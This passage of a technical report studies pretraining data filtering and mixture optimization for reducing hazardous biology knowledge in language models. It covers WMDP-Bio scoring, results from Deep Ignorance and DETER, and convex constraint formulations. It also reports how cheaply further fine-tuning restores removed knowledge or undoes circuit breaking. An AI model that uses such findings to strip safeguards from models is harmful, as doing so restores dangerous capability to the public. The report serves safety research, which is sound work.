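where $x$ is the question, $a_k$ is one of the four answers and $|a_k|$ is its length. Dividing by length stops the score from favoring short answers. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

Both repairs lower scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 72% on all the questions, 65% on the Robust subset and 46% on the cloze subset. Six other models in the comparison also scored lowest on the cloze subset.

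### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from a web corpus. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a final stage of pretraining on higher-quality text. Half of those came from web pages and half from academic papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-like examples.

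They put more scientific text into the annealing stage than the recipe they were following, partly to give the unfiltered model a high WMDP-Bio score that filtering could then reduce. In effect, they chose domain weights by hand to raise a hazard metric. Their comparisons varied only the filtering, so the results don't isolate the effect of the extra scientific text.

The filter had two stages:

1. *A blocklist.* A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics, and a second pass removed terms unrelated to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of them went on to the next stage. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks.
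2. *A classifier.* A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, judged whether each flagged document was really hazardous.

In a test that included ordinary web documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. To keep the amount of science similar, the researchers replaced the deleted annealing documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Applying both stages to all the data took the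 most compute of any version of the filter, but still less than 1% of the compute used for training.

### How far the scores fell

| Accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, Robust subset | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze subset | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
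| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The strong filter brought the model down to chance on the cloze subset, but it removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the Robust subset, where the weak filter removed half. Some of the remaining margin probably comes from guessing, given how well the three larger models did when they saw only the answer options.

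Filtering did little harm to general performance. The weak filter raised the average of the four general tests from 56.1% to 57.9%, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA. Without LAMBADA, the weakly filtered model's average is within 0.2 points of the unfiltered model's, and the strongly filtered model's is about 0.8 points below it. A difference of half a point means little, because the paper gives the unfiltered model's Robust score as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% in different places.

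The filtered models might have done badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice biology questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any with hazardous content. Both models gained about two points on the Robust subset, so the gap between them stayed the same. It is therefore more likely that the filtered models did badly because they lacked the knowledge being tested.

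But the filter had an unusually easy task, because its blocklist and classifier came from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. The result shows that filtering can remove the knowledge the test covers, but it probably overstates the effect on hazardous knowledge from other sources.

Another experiment exposed a weakness in the metric. The researchers rewrote hazardous papers so that their technical content was false, then added them to the annealing data. They expected this to make the models even more ignorant, but scores often rose. They suspect that text that sounds like biology taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions. Automated mixture optimization could have the same problem, because a harmless biology domain might raise the hazard metric without teaching the model anything dangerous.

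Anthropic's study found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues reduced a model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. To compare models, they calculated the share of the margin over chance that survived filtering:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

This is the reported 33% reduction. If the uncertainties are standard errors, a 95% range for the reduction runs from roughly 22% to 44%. The unfiltered model scored well below the 46% that someone would get on the biology questions by choosing the longest answer. It was evidently poor at multiple-choice tests, which left little room for filtering to lower its score.

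Chen, Tucker and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well in tests and still filter pretraining data poorly. Of the classifiers they tested on artificial documents, the best was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines how many harmful documents a classifier catches with how few false alarms it raises). A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Filtering with the small model alone reduced WMDP accuracy, but adding the prompted classifier as a second step made accuracy slightly higher than with no filtering. The researchers think this happened because the artificial documents were too unlike real pretraining data. A developer therefore has to test the trained model to judge a filter, which is also how a mixture optimizer gets its scores.

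### The cost to neighboring knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering caused no overall loss outside biology, but this claim doesn't cover how much ordinary biology a model loses. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly lowered scores on benign chemistry and biology, but they also found a threshold at which those scores did not drop significantly.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides a more precise estimate, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and biology as its neighboring subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They measured how much the filtering lowered the probability of correct answers to test questions.

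Filtering raised the loss on medical answers by 1.24 to 1.39, depending on model size. It also raised the loss on biology answers by 0.30 to 0.49, between a quarter and a third as much. The loss on general questions hardly changed, so a general metric would have missed the damage to biology. Whole-document filtering is imprecise for such closely related subjects. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead.

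### What an average can hide

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Their broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

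In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The score was the rank correlation with laboratory results, where 1 means that the model puts the mutations in the right order. Between the smallest and largest sizes, models trained on unfiltered data gained 0.196 on viral proteins, while models trained without any viral proteins gained only 0.071. Both groups gained about 0.23 on other proteins. The effect of filtering therefore grew with model size, because larger models benefited more from viral data.

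Filtering significantly worsened the prediction of viral sequences at every model size, but it significantly worsened the mutation scores only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Someone who tested only small models on the mutation task could have concluded that filtering had no effect.

The average also masked large differences between viruses. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the 3-billion-parameter model's decline in predicting viral sequences. The unfiltered model had predicted this family best, so there was more room for its performance to fall. On the mutation test, performance clearly declined only for retroviruses and barely changed for some other families.

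An average score on WMDP-Bio could hide the same kind of imbalance. Its questions cover six topics, including dual-use virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. An optimizer might lower the average by reducing a model's knowledge of history while leaving its knowledge of virology intact, so a developer should check each topic separately. The 1,076 cloze questions average about 180 per topic, which is enough to reveal a large imbalance but not a small one.

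### Measuring how long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore what a safeguard removed. To measure it, researchers train the filtered model on the missing subject and record how many steps, tokens or units of compute it needs to match an unfiltered model's score.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on about 305 million tokens of WMDP-related papers, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than models with any of the post-training safeguards the team tested, by more than a factor of ten. Other researchers had found that a few hundred training steps or fewer could undo earlier safeguards.

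Further training on unrelated text from Wikipedia also left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. But the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

Still, 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of the amount used to pretrain the models. The protein-model study estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much training and suggest that getting good data would be the harder part.

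Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed only 0.10 to 0.13 million tokens of medical papers to predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered model, over two thousand times fewer tokens than were used in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from the score chosen as the reference. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly, whereas answering WMDP questions requires specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller and had trained on far less text. A claim that filtering is durable therefore means little without the reference score and the size of the model.

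They also showed that a model's initial lack of knowledge does not reliably predict how long that lack will last. They compared filtering alone with two stronger treatments. Their own method, DETER, occasionally interrupts pretraining with a step that raises the loss on the removed medical text. RMU disrupts a finished model's internal representation of the subject.

| Treatment (about 1 billion parameters) | Rise in loss on medical answers | Tokens needed to recover (millions) |
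|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 |

The RMU model initially appeared to have the least hazardous knowledge, but the DETER model took about fourteen times as much training to recover that knowledge. An optimizer given only the initial hazard score can't account for this difference.

Further training on the removed sequences also restored almost all of the protein models' lost performance, for less than $80 in computing time even at 3 billion parameters. Larger models needed more compute and a larger fraction of their original training tokens to recover, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found with text models. This trend is tentative because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

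They also found that permitted data could restore part of the lost ability. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model on viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09 in rank correlation. Wikipedia text had no such effect in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because it is much less related to the missing subject. A developer who later trains a model on ordinary biology should therefore measure the hazard score again.

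All of these experiments tried to remove the target text entirely. A mixture that only halves a domain's share would leave the model with some of the knowledge, and further training might restore the rest more quickly.

### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering affects what a model learns in training, but it doesn't stop the model from using information that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer.

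The filtered models did well on the open-book test. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at it, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with open-book access.

Any hazard metric based on a model's memory is limited in what it can establish, because a model with web search may find what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that a person with the same search tool could find it too. A company that controls access to its model could even benefit from the model's ability to learn from documents, by giving only approved scientists a database of sensitive papers. Changing the mixture would have the same limitation as filtering, because it also affects only what the model learns in pretraining.

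### Which models to test, and how

For a swarm of small proxies, the most practical hazard metric is the bits per byte on correct answers:

$$h = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{B_q}\log_2 P(a_q \mid x_q)$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions, $x_q$ is a question, $a_q$ is its correct answer and $B_q$ is the answer's length in bytes. A higher $h$ means the model has less hazardous knowledge.

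Accuracy is too coarse for this purpose. Suppose the correct answer to a question has an average log-probability of −2.1 per token and the best wrong answer has −1.9. If a new mixture raises the correct answer's log-probability to −1.95, the model has learned something but still chooses the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy is also noisy. On 1,076 questions, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and a proxy with 30 million parameters would probably be guessing regardless of its mixture. Glarou and Jaggi scored their models by the loss on correct answers for the same reason.

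$h$ also rises when a model becomes worse at scientific writing in general, so the developer should calculate the same quantity for ordinary biology questions and check whether the hazardous answers become harder to predict by a larger amount. Nobody has yet shown that $h$ works for WMDP on models as small as Olmix's proxies, since Glarou and Jaggi tested medicine and their smallest model had 113 million parameters.

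| Measurement | What it requires | Where it is worth using |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on hazardous answers | about 0.5 million tokens of test text | every proxy |
| Bits per byte on ordinary biology answers | a similar amount | every proxy |
| Cloze and Robust accuracy | a model that scores well above chance | larger models |
| Open-book accuracy | a model that can use a passage in its prompt | a few final models |
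| Tamper resistance | up to 305 million tokens of training per run | a few final models |
| Exercises with human experts | specialists' time and secure procedures | a few final models |

The two measurements for proxies add almost nothing to the cost of training them.

Tamper tests on proxies would require more compute and provide little information. *Deep Ignorance* used four runs per model, which would add about 40% to the 3 billion tokens each Olmix proxy trains on. Very small models also recover too quickly for useful comparisons. The protein models with 8 and 35 million parameters had already caught up by the first check.

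Running the same tests on a final model takes little compute compared with training it. The tampering runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, while pretraining one model took about five days on 128. A developer with enough compute to train a final model can therefore include tamper resistance in its acceptance tests, but training compute limits how many final models it can test.

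## Writing a safety objective the optimizer can solve

A developer who has scored every proxy on hazardous questions must then add that score to the optimizer's objective. This takes little work with Olmix. The developer keeps minimizing general loss and adds limits that keep hazardous questions hard for the model and stop ordinary biology questions from becoming harder. Standard software can still find the exact optimum. DoReMi provides no way to include a hazard score, and methods that optimize toward a chosen target behave badly when the developer reverses the sign to steer away from that target. Even with Olmix, the limits can conflict, leaving no mixture that meets them all.

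Hazard loss here is bits per byte on hazardous answers, where higher is safer. General loss is bits per byte on unrelated tasks.

### Which optimizers accept a hazard target

DoReMi would raise the share of virology papers as long as its proxy model predicted them worse than the reference model did. To lower the share instead, a developer could reverse the sign of the excess loss for that one domain. The domain's weight would then shrink at every step until only the smoothing constant kept it above zero. That amounts to deleting the domain, which the developer could have done without running DoReMi.

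Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, also point out that DoReMi can't serve a target outside the training domains, which rules out a set of test questions. Their own method can. It trains one small proxy and compares gradients, which describe how a loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. If the gradients for a training domain and for the target point the same way, learning from that domain also improves the target. At each step the algorithm computes this alignment for every domain $j$ and updates the weights:

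$$W_j = \langle \nabla \ell_j,\ \nabla \ell_{\text{target}} \rangle, \qquad p_j \leftarrow \frac{p_j\, e^{\eta W_j/\mu}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{\eta W_k/\mu}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ limits how fast the domain weights move. DoGE returns the average weights over the run. In a test with seven domains, where the target was the average loss across them, DoGE used an 82-million-parameter proxy to set the weights for a 684-million-parameter model. These weights improved the larger model's average accuracy on six reasoning tasks by 1.7 points over equal weights.

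To aim DoGE at safety, a developer could subtract a multiple $\omega$ of the alignment with hazardous questions:

$$W_j = \langle \nabla \ell_j,\ \nabla \ell_{\text{general}} \rangle - \omega\, \langle \nabla \ell_j,\ \nabla \ell_{\text{hazard}} \rangle$$

A domain would then gain weight if it taught general tasks without teaching hazardous ones. But early in training almost any English text helps with almost any English question, so the second term would also count against useful domains. The rule also accounts only for the next training step, so it could favor text that only briefly makes the proxy worse at hazardous answers. Fan and colleagues found that the preferred domains shift during a run from scientific papers and Stack Exchange to web pages and Wikipedia, so the average combines weights suited to different stages.

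Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, train one model per domain and combine the models' predictions. If $P_i(x)$ is the probability that the model for domain $i$ gives to a target example $x$, MixMin minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} -\log \sum_i p_i P_i(x)$$

over the weights, where $D$ is the set of target examples. This function is convex. Weights that took 0.15% of the compute needed to train a 410-million-parameter model improved its loss by 1% to 5% on four targets, including science questions and mathematical web pages.

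Reversing the sign turns this into maximizing a convex function. Because the function curves upward, its maximum is at a corner of the set of mixtures, where a single domain has all the weight. A reversed MixMin would therefore select only the domain least informative about the hazard, which might be computer code. Adding general loss to the objective would discourage this, but the combined function might not be convex, so a solver could stop at a mixture that is better than similar mixtures but worse than some very different ones.

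A limit on hazard loss avoids the corner problem. Requiring a loss of at least $\tau$ on one example means requiring $\sum_i p_i P_i(x) \le e^{-\tau}$, which is linear in the weights. But a limit depends on the predicted level of the loss, whereas choosing the best mixture depends only on the ranking. In their chemistry experiments, Thudi and colleagues found that the combined predictions were much worse than those of a new model trained on the chosen mixture. If the same happened with hazardous questions, the combined predictions would overestimate the trained model's loss, and an unsafe mixture could pass.

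They also scored each multiple-choice question and its answer together as one text. With a hazard target, a domain could then look safe just because its model predicts the wording of the questions poorly.

Swarm methods that fit one function per task suit a safety target much better, because a hazard metric is just one more function to fit. Researchers regularly change the target. *LinMix* (2026) optimizes mixtures of web text separately for science questions, commonsense questions and the loss on another corpus. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reuses one set of proxies for different criteria.

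The choice of target can clearly affect a large model's performance. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with mixture weights that minimized average loss over the seven training domains did worse overall than another whose weights were chosen for a different target. Chen, Miao and colleagues' survey lists limited transfer between objectives as an open problem. A developer should therefore optimize directly for the safety objective instead of assuming that a small adjustment to an old mixture will be enough.

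The objective can also be to imitate a safer model. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) sets the mixture weights to move a base model toward a target model, comparing the two by the probabilities they give to text. The target could be a model trained on filtered data, which lacks the hazardous knowledge but is otherwise normal. However, a developer with a filter good enough to produce that model could simply use the filter instead.

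### Four ways to write the objective

Let $G(p)$ and $H(p)$ be the predicted general loss and predicted hazard loss of a mixture $p$, and let $p_0$ be the mixture that is best for general performance alone.

| Objective | In symbols | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | minimize $G(p) - \omega H(p)$ | the weight $\omega$ |
| Least hazardous knowledge under a ceiling on general loss | maximize $H(p)$ with $G(p) \le G(p_0) + \varepsilon$ | the tolerance $\varepsilon$ |
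| Best general performance under a floor on hazard loss | minimize $G(p)$ with $H(p) \ge \tau$ | the floor $\tau$ |
| Pareto front | repeat the previous row for many values of $\tau$ | a point on the resulting curve |

The weighted sum is the shortest objective to write, but its weight $\omega$ makes it the hardest to set. The weight determines how much extra general loss the developer will accept for each unit of added hazard loss, and there is no obvious way to choose it in advance. The objective also rewards higher hazard loss without limit, even when the only remaining way to raise it is to make the model worse at biology.

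Setting a ceiling on general loss is the most direct way to test whether a model can know less about a hazard at equal general performance. Researchers have used such ceilings in continued pretraining, where the goal is to teach a trained model a new subject without damaging what it already knows. *D-CPT Law* (Que, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to smaller experiments to choose a mixture that would teach chemistry to a 1.8-billion-parameter model while raising its general loss by no more than 3%. The resulting mixture was 92.4% chemistry text, and training on it gave a general loss of 2.9445, compared with a prediction of 2.9458 and a ceiling of about 2.946.

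Their result shows that a developer can predict where a ceiling will take effect. But their case was easier than a safety target because they had only one proportion to choose, between two kinds of text, and they wanted both losses to be low.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, use a similar ceiling and show how it relates to a weighted sum. They add the amount by which general loss exceeds the ceiling to the objective, multiplied by a constant called a Lagrange multiplier. For a floor on hazard loss, the same step gives

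$$G(p) + \omega\,(\tau - H(p))$$

which differs from the weighted sum only by the constant $\omega\tau$. In a well-behaved problem, the two forms can therefore select the same mixture. The practical difference is that the developer sets a limit in bits per byte and the solver works out the matching weight. That weight is also informative, because it gives the increase in general loss per unit of extra hazard loss at the chosen point.

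The same tolerance can lead to different mixtures at different scales. Gu and colleagues predicted that the largest acceptable share of financial text in training was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9% for one with 940 million.

A floor on hazard loss suits a developer who has already decided how poorly the model must perform on hazardous material. It also requires the smallest change to Olmix, since it keeps the original objective and only adds a constraint. Solving the problem again for a series of floors traces the Pareto front, the set of mixtures where neither score can be improved without worsening the other. This requires no new proxies, and it lets the developer see how much each floor worsens the original objective before choosing one. The weighted sum can miss parts of the front. Where the front is non-convex, a tiny change in $\omega$ makes the solution jump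 from one end of the non-convex section to the other.

### Keeping the problem convex

A floor on a single hazard task keeps Olmix's optimization convex, so the exact solver still works. The derivation below is original to this report, but it takes only one line of algebra.

Suppose the fitted function for a hazard task has Olmix's log-linear form, $H(p) = c + \exp(a \cdot p)$, where $a \cdot p$ is the sum of the domain weights multiplied by their coefficients. For any floor $\tau$ above $c$,

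$$c + \exp(a \cdot p) \ge \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a \cdot p \ge \ln(\tau - c)$$

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so the floor is a linear inequality in the weights, like the limit on repetition that Olmix already includes. (If $\tau$ is $c$ or less, every mixture meets the floor, because the exponential is always positive.) A ceiling of $\beta$ on a benign task likewise becomes $a \cdot p \le \ln(\beta - c)$.

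A developer can therefore set limits on as many individual tasks as necessary, and the problem stays convex. CVXPY, the software that Chen, Murray and colleagues use, will find the best mixture or report that none meets all the limits.

Maximizing hazard loss under a ceiling on general loss is also tractable. With one hazard task, maximizing $H(p)$ is equivalent to maximizing the linear function $a \cdot p$. With several tasks, the developer can maximize the smallest margin by which any task's loss exceeds its floor. The weighted sum is not convex because it subtracts an exponential, but subtracting $\omega\,(a \cdot p)$ instead would make it convex.

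A floor on the average loss of several hazard tasks does not stay convex. In a hypothetical corpus of toxin papers, virology papers and web text, one hazard task covers toxins and another covers virology. Each task has a loss of $0.70 + \exp(-4q)$, where $q$ is the share of the mixture made up of papers on its subject. Web text affects neither loss.

| Toxin papers | Virology papers | Toxin loss | Virology loss | Average |
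|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.149 | 1.700 | 1.425 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.370 | 1.370 | 1.370 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.700 | 1.149 | 1.425 |

A floor of 1.40 on the average allows the two lopsided mixtures but rules out the one halfway between them. This leaves a gap in the set of permitted mixtures, so a solver that starts on one side may never find a better mixture on the other. An average floor is also poor safety policy, because it accepts a model with extensive knowledge of toxins as long as it has no knowledge of virology. Setting a separate floor for each subject solves both problems.

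A developer who still needs a limit on the average can use a stricter linear constraint, $\bar{a} \cdot p \ge \ln(\tau - \bar{c})$, where the bars denote averages over the tasks. This guarantees an average hazard loss of at least $\tau$, because the average of several exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average exponent. It also rejects some mixtures that meet the original limit, including the two lopsided ones in the table.

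One floor for each of the six topics in WMDP-Bio would be a reasonable compromise. Single questions shouldn't have their own floors because, as Chen, Murray and colleagues note, a function for one task has to fit noisier measurements than a function for an average.

Other surrogates have different problems. *LinMix* uses a linear function, which predicts about as well as Olmix's exponential form or better, and a floor on an average of linear functions is still a linear constraint. But a linear function can't represent diminishing returns, so if the model learns more per token from the last traces of hazardous text than from the rest, the surrogate will underestimate the benefit of removing them. RegMix's decision trees allow any objective, because the developer can predict scores for random mixtures and discard those that break a limit. However, few random mixtures will meet a high floor,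 and random search did poorly in Olmix's tests even without a floor.

The log-linear form also ignores specific interactions between domains, because each domain has one coefficient per task regardless of what else is in the mixture. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for effects that depend on two domains appearing together by fitting their formula to 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. The strongest positive interactions were between code and science and between code and mathematics.

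These associations come from models that already existed, so they don't prove that the combinations caused the gains. But Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models on mixtures they predicted would be good or bad, and the predicted rankings held. Hazardous knowledge could also depend on a combination, such as microbiology and laboratory protocols. A floor that ignores the interaction could then accept a mixture with plenty of both. Adding a term for the product of the two weights would describe the effect better, but the constraint would no longer be linear and the problem might not be convex.

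### What counts as equal

Two models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds will score slightly differently, because the seed determines random choices such as the order of the training data. "Equal general performance" therefore needs a tolerance, and a sensible one is the difference that two runs of the same mixture would show by chance.

The developer estimates run-to-run variation by training several models on $p_0$ with different seeds and calculating the standard deviation $s$ of their general losses. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, so about 95% of such differences are smaller in magnitude than $2s\sqrt{2}$, which serves as the tolerance. If $s$ were 0.003 bits per byte, the tolerance would be about 0.0085 bits per byte.

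The 3% loss that Que and colleagues allowed would be far too large here. By that standard, Olmix's best mixture would count as equal to the one from the restricted swarm, which scored 2.7% worse, although Chen, Murray and colleagues treated that difference as a good reason to reject the restriction. A 3% loss may be reasonable when a developer is turning a general model into a chemistry specialist, but it doesn't support a claim that the safety objective left general performance intact.

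Imprecise measurement should make this test harder to pass. If the developer trains one model on each mixture and finds no significant difference, the test may have been too weak to detect one. A better rule is to fix the tolerance beforehand and require the measured increase in general loss plus its margin of error to stay within it. With three runs per mixture and the same $s$, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.005. The new mixture would pass if its average general loss were at most about 0.0035 higher.

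Random variation may be small compared with the effect of the mixture. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* reports that models trained on different mixtures diverge much more than models trained on different samples of the same mixture.

### A worked example

An invented corpus has three domains: general web text, benign biology and hazardous biology. Their shares are $g$, $b$ and $h$, and they start at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The fitted functions for hazardous questions and ordinary biology questions are

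$$H(p) = 0.70 + \exp(-0.2g - 1.5b - 4h)$$

$$B(p) = 0.65 + \exp(-0.2g - 4b - 1.5h)$$

Each kind of biology text helps most with its own questions but also helps with questions of the other kind. The coefficient of −1.5 on $b$ in the first formula means a model can use ordinary biology to answer some hazardous questions.

| Mixture | $g$ | $b$ | $h$ | Hazard loss | Biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
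| Starting point | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 1.384 | 1.239 |
| Hazardous share moved to web | 0.920 | 0.080 | 0 | 1.438 | 1.254 |
| Hazardous share removed, biology loss unchanged | 0.913 | 0.087 | 0 | 1.431 | 1.239 |
| Floor of 1.48 on hazard loss | 0.963 | 0.037 | 0 | 1.480 | 1.361 |
| Web text only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.519 | 1.469 |

In this example, moving the whole hazardous share to web text raises hazard loss from 1.384 to 1.438 bits per byte. Biology loss also rises slightly, because the model had learned some ordinary biology from the hazardous papers. Giving about a third of the freed share to benign biology instead undoes the rise in biology loss and still leaves hazard loss at 1.431, which is 0.047 higher than it was originally.

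Suppose the developer sets a floor of 1.48. The derivation above turns it into $-0.2g - 1.5b - 4h \ge \ln 0.78$, or about −0.248. Removing all the hazardous text isn't enough, so the solver has to cut benign biology as well. With $h = 0$ and $g = 1 - b$, the inequality becomes $0.2 + 1.3b \le 0.248$, so $b$ can be at most about 0.037, less than half its starting share. Biology loss rises to about 1.36. This is an increase of 0.122 for the extra 0.049 of hazard loss, whereas the first 0.047 required no increase in biology loss.

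If biology were one of 52 equally weighted tasks in the general metric, a rise of 0.122 in its loss would increase the average by 0.0023, well within the tolerance of 0.0085. Loss on adjacent benign knowledge therefore needs its own ceiling. If the developer caps biology loss at 1.239, the highest possible hazard loss is 1.431, so no mixture can meet a floor of 1.48. The solver will report this before anyone trains a full-size model.

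The example also shows why a weighted sum is hard to control. If the developer minimizes $B(p) - \omega H(p)$, a weight of $\omega = 2.35$ gives a biology share of 0.087. Raising the weight by 13%, to 2.66, cuts the share to less than 0.04, and at 2.93 the share is zero.

The hazard floor should be no higher than the loss of a model trained without any text on the topic. In the example, that level is about 1.438, the result with no hazardous text and the same share of benign biology. Once all the hazardous text is gone, the loss can rise further only by making the model worse at something else. A very high hazard loss also isn't necessarily safer. A model trained on misleading text could give the correct answer an unusually low probability, and someone who noticed the pattern could use it to identify that answer.

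A developer can estimate this level by training a few proxies without the hazardous domain. A swarm in which some mixtures omit whole domains may already include such proxies. The estimate will be somewhat low if the web domain contains stray hazardous documents, so proxies trained on carefully filtered text would give a better reference.

Prediction errors reduce the room further. If the surrogate's hazard predictions are typically wrong by 0.02, the developer should set the floor 0.02 above the level the model needs to reach. This margin would use up more than 40% of the 0.047 available without harm to biology.

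Olmix's KL penalty worsens the problem by pulling hazardous text back into the mixture. Suppose the starting point is the natural distribution, the floor is 1.43, and the general tasks don't favor any of the three domains. The mixture that meets the floor with the smallest penalty is about 0.929 web, 0.062 biology and 0.009 hazardous text. It keeps almost half the hazardous text and removes more than a fifth of the benign biology. A mixture of 0.912 web, 0.088 biology and no hazardous text has the same hazard loss but a lower biology loss, 1.236 instead of 1.289.

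This happens because the KL penalty depends on proportional changes. Cutting a domain to zero is an extreme change even if its natural share is tiny, so the solver spreads the reduction across both biology domains. A ceiling on biology loss would limit this spread. The developer could also remove the hazardous domain from the mixture and apply the penalty only to the proportions of the remaining domains.

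## Whether domain weights can separate hazardous text from useful text

The worked example in the previous section gave hazardous biology a domain of its own, so the optimizer could remove it and keep the rest. Developers divide real corpora by source or by topic, and both methods put hazardous and ordinary biology in the same domain. A hazard classifier can produce purer domains, but a developer who has one could also use it to delete the hazardous text directly, which leaves less for an optimizer to do.

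### One choice at three levels of detail

Domain weights, document filters and token masks all control how much a model learns from each token. In every case training minimizes

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t(\theta)$$

where $\ell_t(\theta)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on token $t$ of the corpus, and $w_t$ is the average number of times training counts that loss. The methods differ in which tokens have to share the same $w_t$.

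| Method | Unit with a single weight | Possible weights | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain weights | a domain, often billions of tokens | anything up to the repetition limit | measured effect on proxy models |
| Document filter | one document | keep or drop | a classifier's score |
| Token mask | one token | keep or drop | a classifier's score |

Domain weights give every token in domain $j$ the same weight, $w_t = p_j R / N_j$, which is the number of tokens drawn from the domain divided by the number available. If each document were its own domain, a mixture could therefore reproduce any document filter, but no swarm could estimate the effects of millions of domains. The practical problem is how coarse the domains can be while still separating hazardous text from useful text.

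### Source domains and topic domains

Grouping text by source separates subjects poorly because a single source can cover almost all of them. Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, studied a 627-billion-token corpus with seven sources and found that the two web-crawl sources contained text on most of the topics in their study. RegMix and a simpler sampling rule both produced better models when they weighted topics instead of sources.

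Olmix takes its 24 topics from *Organize the Web*, which drafted the definitions by hand, refined them by having a large language model label sample pages, and trained a small classifier to label 200 billion tokens of web text. The Health topic covers medicine, wellness, mental health, veterinary science and nutrition. Science & Technology covers physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, biotechnology and engineering. A paper on how a virus spreads between hosts could be labeled Health, along with diet advice, or Science & Technology, along with bridge design.

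A little algebra shows how much this limits the optimizer. Let $h_j$ be the fraction of domain $j$ that is hazardous and $b_j$ the fraction that is useful biology. The amount of hazardous text per unit of useful biology in the whole mixture is

$$\frac{\sum_j p_j h_j}{\sum_j p_j b_j}$$

If every domain contains some useful biology, the mixture's ratio of hazardous text to useful biology is a weighted average of the domains' own ratios $h_j/b_j$, so no choice of weights can bring it below the lowest domain ratio. Suppose Science & Technology is 0.5% hazardous text and 20% useful biology, a ratio of 1 to 40, while Health is 0.2% and 10%, a ratio of 1 to 50. Moving all the weight from Science & Technology to Health would reduce the hazardous text per page of useful biology by only a fifth.

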